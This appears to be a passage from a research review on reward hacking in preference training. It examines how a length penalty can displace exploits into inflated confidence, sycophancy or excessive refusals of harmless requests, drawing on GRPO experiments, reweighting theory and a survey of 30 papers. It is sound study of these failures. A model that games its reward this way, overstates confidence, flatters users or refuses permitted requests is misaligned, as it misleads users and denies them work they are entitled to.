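When features are correlated, a correction can also increase the spread of the reward. In one example, the original reward gives length a weight of 0.5 and confidence and quality weights of 1 each, and length has correlations of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing length increases the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2. Rescaling the reward to its original spread would then weaken the remaining terms.

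#### A model that learns a different cue

Retraining a reward model to correct its reliance on one feature can change how much it relies on others. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training images but fail elsewhere. Earlier methods had assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut.

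The UrbanCars dataset, created by Li and colleagues, contains two shortcuts. The classifier has to recognise a car's body type, but the background and another object in the picture also give clues. The 8,000 training images are split evenly between two body types, so only the clues are unbalanced. On UrbanCars and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. They report that their proposed method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces reliance on several shortcuts without this effect.

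Shortcuts also differ in strength. *MiMu* (2025) tested image classifiers with backgrounds and watermarks as misleading clues and found that the classifiers relied only weakly on the watermarks. Correcting for a strong shortcut might therefore leave in place a weaker one that had attracted little attention.

Substitution can also happen when a developer trains a reward model without letting it use length. Suppose annotators' judgments follow the sum of length, confidence and quality, and length and confidence have a correlation of 0.5 in the data. If a least-squares fit can use only confidence and quality, the weight on confidence rises from 1 to 1.5, because confidence now also stands in for length. Subtracting a length term from a finished reward model leaves that weight at 1.

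The table compares the trained policy's average confidence in each case. It assumes that length and quality are uncorrelated, that β is 1 before any correction, and that features have the same correlations in the annotators' data as in the starting model's answers.

| Correlation of length and confidence | No correction | Length subtracted, same β | Length subtracted, same KL divergence | Reward refitted without length, same β |
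|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.50 |

When the correlation is 0.5, subtracting length lowers confidence, but refitting cancels that benefit. If the correlation exists only in the annotators' data and not in the starting model's answers, refitting makes things worse, raising average confidence from 1.0 to 1.5. Methods such as ODIN or counterfactual training pairs change how the reward model learns, so a developer can't predict their effects from the fixed-β result for a finished reward model and has to check the reward model's reliance on other features again.

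### Who decides which features are spurious

The taxonomy counts a change in an untargeted feature only if the feature is spurious, so someone has to choose which features to list and decide which of them are spurious. If a length penalty leads a model to use more numbered lists, a developer will count the change as substitution only if they consider the lists decorative rather than helpful to readers.

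Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who corrects a feature has already declared it spurious, so their argument applies whether or not the declaration is right. That settles the status of only the targeted feature. Whether the outcome is removal or improvement with a side effect depends on the status of the other features.

Length is especially difficult because it usually counts as relevant to quality under the definition. If a correction for flattery made answers longer, that would therefore not count as substitution, even if the added words were padding. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses some such cases and call it conservative.

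Someone also has to judge true quality, and experts can disagree about it. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Jafari Meimandi and others in which three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate the same responses about mental health. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the disagreement came from incompatible clinical approaches, so collecting more ratings wouldn't resolve it. The choice of psychiatrist could therefore determine whether a correction appears to raise or lower quality.

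In practice, no measured change is exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes within a margin based on the standard error, and they deliberately don't widen that margin when a developer tracks many features. With five independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate each, a correction that moved none of them would still appear to cause at least one side effect about 23% of the time. But in small studies, the margins are wide enough to hide real changes.

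Averages can also hide changes. If a policy flatters users more when they are wrong and less when they are right, average flattery may stay the same while the answers become more harmful. A developer who measures only length, confidence and sycophancy learns nothing about other features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even with a good test, a developer can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel".

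### When audit data can be enough

The first theorem depends on audit data that differs from the starting model's answers. If the audit answers are a random sample from the starting model and β is known, the developer can estimate both trained policies without training either one. The optimum formula says how much more or less probable each answer becomes, so each audit answer gets the weight

exp(reward/β)

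divided by the total weight for its prompt. Weighted averages of quality and of each feature then estimate what the policy trained on the original reward would do. Repeating the calculation with the corrected reward gives the second policy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this agrees with their second theorem, since the weights turn audit data into a measurement of the trained policies.

The method works poorly when training moves the policy far from its starting model, because a few answers then carry nearly all the weight. In the example with three independent features, the original reward has a variance of 3, and the effective sample size is about exp(−3/β²) times the actual size. This gives an effective size of about 50 for 1,000 audit answers at β = 1, and about six for a million answers at β = 0.5.

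Reweighting also describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. It gives no information about answers missing from the starting model's sample, so if a new form of flattery is too rare to appear in the audit data, its estimated frequency stays at zero however strongly the reward favours it.

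## Experiments that look for a displaced exploit

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with and without a length penalty and measured more than their length.

They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork Llama 8B minus a charge for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each value, changing only the random seed. Each run took 600 steps and limited answers to 256 tokens.

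Every policy then answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that needs only a letter as an answer, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which offers no options. On TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right. A third test measured how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it without giving a reason. The table shows averages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

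| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |
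| Right answers abandoned | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

At λ = 8, stated confidence was four points higher than without a penalty, while TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling it could not fix that. The policies trained without a penalty had about the same accuracy and confidence as the starting model, so the penalty caused the change, not preference training alone. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality.

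### How much of the damage is displacement

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence accounts for the other four. The starting model was already overconfident, with average confidence of 81% and accuracy of 56%, so a loss of factual recall with no change in stated confidence would produce most of the increase. Only the rise in confidence needs a separate explanation.

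The penalty also had little padding to remove. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, probably in part because of the 256-token limit. By contrast, in the GR³ experiments, plain GRPO with a Skywork Llama 8B reward model doubled the length of Qwen3 8B's answers. In this experiment, λ = 4 brought answers back to roughly their starting length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were at or within the margin of error. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an excessive penalty than about one that only removes an exploit.

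The experiment measured quality by TriviaQA accuracy, which made a favourable result almost impossible. Ordinary training had not lowered that accuracy, so the penalty had no loss to reverse. Any improvement from shorter answers would show in the quality of the chat answers, which the experiment did not measure.

A general loss of ability could also explain the fall on TriviaQA. The steady MMLU score counts against this, but picking a letter is easier than recalling a name, so moderate damage might appear only on TriviaQA. The four runs at λ = 8 must also have differed a lot, because the interval extends about 12 points either way, while the sampling error of a single run on 1,000 questions is only about three. One or two very bad runs could account for much of the average fall.

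Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the penalty led to more refusals, which would count as wrong answers on TriviaQA. Widespread refusals seem unlikely, because the policy's stated confidence averaged 84%, and refusals would probably come with low confidence.

The largest gap in the evidence is that a displaced exploit should earn reward, but the experiment did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the length penalty was added. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it probably did, since reward models often favour confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedges. They suggest checking this by regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held constant. Ordinary chat prompts rarely ask for a probability, so the higher stated probabilities on TriviaQA would have to carry over from more confident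 prose.

They also cite an independent audit in which the same reward model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. The audit didn't cover stated confidence, but it makes other side effects plausible, and the GRPO experiment didn't look for them.

The absence of a clear change in sycophancy is also weak evidence, because a modest change could easily fall within the intervals of six points either way. A rate of 58% can still rise a long way, although Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model abandoned right answers so often that there was little room for an increase. All of these results come from one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting models.

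### Correlation across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues also compared curve subtraction with projection in a best-of-64 test, using five reward models to choose among answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Three of these researchers, including Fein, had also worked on projection.

The averages match those Fein and colleagues reported. Subtracting the curve nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length in responses pooled across AlpacaEval prompts, but slightly strengthened it among responses to the same prompt.

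An invented example shows how both can happen. One prompt is about boiling an egg and the other is about starting a compost heap. The reward model ignores length when it compares answers to the same prompt, but it scores the compost answers higher than the egg answers.

| Prompt | Words | Score | Fitted line | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Egg | 60 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
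| Compost | 100 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Compost | 140 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

Before the correction, the pooled correlation between score and length is 0.89, although the two answers to each prompt have the same score. Subtracting the line reduces the pooled correlation to exactly zero, but the shorter answer to each prompt then scores 0.4 higher, so best-of-N selection would always pick it. The correction has created a bias against length that the pooled correlation does not show.

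The table gives the real correlations within AlpacaEval prompts. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the selected answers with those the uncorrected reward model picked, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | After curve | After projection | Win rate, curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
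| Ai2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Projection had the higher win rate on four of the five reward models and moved every correlation towards zero. However, the correlation within prompts also predicted quality poorly. After curve subtraction, Skywork Qwen 0.6B had the strongest bias in the table but picked slightly better answers than before. Projection nearly eliminated the Ai2 model's correlation but gave it the lowest win rate in the table. The correlation within prompts is more relevant than the pooled one, but a developer who used it would still need to check the selected answers.

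On GSM8K, the correlation between length and score within prompts was positive for all five reward models after curve subtraction, so the same method now favoured longer answers. If the scores in the invented example were swapped, so that the egg answers scored 2 and the compost answers 1, the line would slope downwards and the longer answer to each prompt would gain 0.4. Something similar may have happened with the maths problems, since harder ones plausibly lead to longer solutions and lower scores. The share of correct answers among the Ai2 model's selections fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy under the other four models changed by less than a percentage point.

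The comparison may be somewhat unfair to curve subtraction. Huang and colleagues provide a constant for adjusting its strength, and Lamparth and colleagues left it at 1 for every reward model. Testing weaker settings might have shown whether the correction was too strong. They also didn't measure confidence, flattery or formatting in the selected answers, so the lower win rates could come from substitution or from overcorrection. Curve subtraction's lowest win rate was only 1.8 points below parity. The results are good evidence that a correction can pass a pooled check and fail in use, but they aren't evidence that a second exploit grew.

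### Exploits that remained after a correction

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several chat models using PPO with a length penalty. As training went on, they had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of the starting models. The penalty made training more stable than with ordinary PPO, but the win rate still fell late in training. Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to exploits that length does not capture, such as excessive caution.

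Excessive caution could be a displaced exploit. Refusals are short, so a length penalty might favour them directly. But Miao and colleagues also describe excessive caution as a typical exploit in preference training, and they trained their reward model on HH-RLHF, which includes comparisons about harmful requests. The reward model may therefore have favoured refusals even without a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that Miao and colleagues give examples of over-cautious answers but do not measure how common they were without the penalty, so the result shows that excessive caution remained but not that it grew.

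Their proposed alternative targets a change inside the model rather than a named feature of its answers. They observed that the final layer's output became smaller relative to its input during training, and that this change was largest in answers GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking. They define a layer's "energy loss" as the sum of the absolute values going in minus the sum of those coming out, and penalise its distance from the starting model's value. With Llama 3 8B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the resulting policy won 58% of comparisons with the length-penalised one and lost 16%. This suggests that much of the damage was unrelated to length, although the evidence again depends mostly on GPT-4's judgments.

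Lamparth and colleagues cite Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) as a related case. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. Lamparth and colleagues report that Africa and Mani found misaligned behaviour outside the training's target, and add that earlier work attributes such cases to incomplete coverage or a change in the kinds of prompts and answers. Neither explanation requires one exploit to grow because another has shrunk.

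Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment that gives a clearer sign of a new shortcut. Wang, Donoway and Murfet gave training pairs different weights to reduce a reward model's biases, and its accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons then fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. These pairs counted for less under the new weights, and the reward model leaned towards refusing harmless requests. They did not train a policy on this reward model, so the effect on a chat model is unknown.

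### Whether shorter answers are more sycophantic

The side effects of a length penalty depend on which other features correlate with length in the starting model's answers. Suppose that when users ask who was right in a quarrel, a model gives short and long answers equally often, and sides with the user in 60% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones. If a penalty raises the share of short answers to 80% and changes nothing else, the model will side with the user in 56% of all answers, up from 50%. If the two percentages were reversed, so that long answers were more sycophantic, the same penalty would lower the overall rate to 44%.

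#### Evidence that the two exploits go together

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that length exploits and sycophancy tended to rise and fall together. They trained one policy, the hacker, to find answers that a fixed reward model overrates, and a classifier, the auditor, to recognise such answers from the reward model's hidden states. When the hacker trained only on length exploits, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 41.8%. Lamparth and colleagues note that the effect also ran in the other direction.

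The auditor then served as a defence during ordinary PPO:

corrected reward = reward × (auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that the auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, while one rated at 0.2 keeps 4%. An auditor trained only on length exploits reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, nearly as much as one trained on sycophancy, which reduced it to 38.4%. The auditor trained on sycophancy also cut average length from 347 tokens to 178.

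This is a counterexample to the general claim that suppressing one exploit makes another grow, but it is only weak evidence about a plain length penalty. The auditor learned to recognise answers that a reward model overrates, using signs in the hidden states that were evidently similar for length and sycophancy. A per-token penalty doesn't use those signs and applies equally to padding and useful detail.

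#### Evidence that endorsement is shorter

Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite association in existing data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They used 14,375 answers from eight models to posts where the forum had judged the poster at fault. An AI judge had labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour. Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the model and the post. Six of the eight models showed this pattern.

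One likely reason is that telling someone they behaved badly takes explanation, while "you did nothing wrong" does not. If so, a length penalty would favour endorsement on prompts like these. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained fit the same pattern, since they were more sycophantic and wrote shorter answers.

The evidence has several weaknesses. When the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, verdicts in the author's favour were not reliably associated with the length of the full answer (15 characters shorter, interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer). The judge's label may itself depend on length, because a short answer has less room for criticism. Lamparth and colleagues also had to infer from the data which value of the label meant endorsement, and a mistake would reverse the result. The labels agreed with the separate verdicts 72.1% of the time, so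 a mistake is unlikely.

A more basic limitation is that the data contains only one full answer per model and post. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of different answers by the same model to the same prompt, so the association matters among those answers. Shorter answers could be more endorsing across models and posts even if there is no such pattern among one model's answers to the same post.

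The two findings can both be true. Padded answers written to exploit a reward model may also be sycophantic, while in ordinary replies to people who behaved badly, disagreeing takes more words than agreeing. A length penalty could then reduce sycophancy in a policy that pads heavily and increase it in one that doesn't. In the GRPO experiment, where the policy had hardly lengthened its answers, any effect on sycophancy was too small to detect.

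#### Room to reconsider an answer

Shorter replies can also change how a model handles disagreement. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) limited the length of replies from four open models without training them. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU or from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A simulated user then said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could write a reply before giving its final answer.

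| Model and questions | Reply limit, tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

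The short limit did not make the models abandon more right answers, except by a negligible amount for Qwen3 8B. It mainly stopped them from correcting wrong ones. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

For Qwen3 4B on MMLU with the longer limit, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points. The challenge helps whenever a is below c / (c + k), which is 76% here.

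Cutting replies off at a token limit differs from penalizing length in training, because a policy trained to be brief learns to finish its replies. Even at a limit of 256 tokens, 83% of Qwen3 4B's replies were incomplete. Still, the result suggests that a length penalty could reduce self-correction, a loss the GRPO experiment would have missed. Lamparth and colleagues measured how often policies abandoned right answers and how often they changed any answer, but neither figure shows how many wrong answers they corrected. Both figures could therefore stay about the same while self-correction fell.

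Lee also tried to reduce sycophancy directly by adding a fixed direction to Qwen3 4B's hidden states. When the model could not reason before answering, the strongest setting cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. The model became less likely to change any answer, much as projection made reward models less likely to accept users' suggestions, whether right or wrong. Lee tested only one form of challenge and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

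### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training. They asked whether each paper had measured the correction's effect on quality using the policy's own answers, and whether it had checked the features that the correction did not target.

| Evidence about the corrected policy | Papers |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
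| Quality rose, but checks on untargeted features were missing or incomplete | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

None of the 30 papers had the evidence needed to certify that an exploit was removed. The standard is demanding because it requires measuring quality and a stated list of superficial features under both the corrected and uncorrected policies. A paper without those measurements may still describe a correction that worked perfectly, so the survey shows how rarely researchers check for a displaced exploit, but not how often one occurs.

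The five papers in the first row have Singhal, Park, Bu, Huang and Fein as first authors, and the evidence against them varies. For Huang and Fein, it comes from Lamparth and colleagues' best-of-64 comparison, not from the original papers. For Bu, it concerns the length-balanced data used as a baseline, while the proposed method, ALBM, improved on ordinary training. For Park, it is the disputed drop on TL;DR. Where a paper gave no margin of error, Lamparth and colleagues considered only the direction of the change, so even a small drop could count against it. None of the five papers measured untargeted features well enough to distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

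The twelve papers in the second row include ODIN, FiMi-RM, RRM and CROME. A few of them tracked something besides quality. CROME measured how often the selected answers refused harmless requests, a feature it did not target. It found a small side effect, with a refusal rate 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with an ordinary reward model for every number of candidates tested.

Lamparth and colleagues also report that none of the 30 papers they surveyed measured confidence in the policy's own answers. This partly reflects which papers they chose. They did not include Leng and colleagues, who measured the stated confidence of trained policies alongside their general quality, or Beigi and colleagues, who tested how a defence against one exploit affected another.
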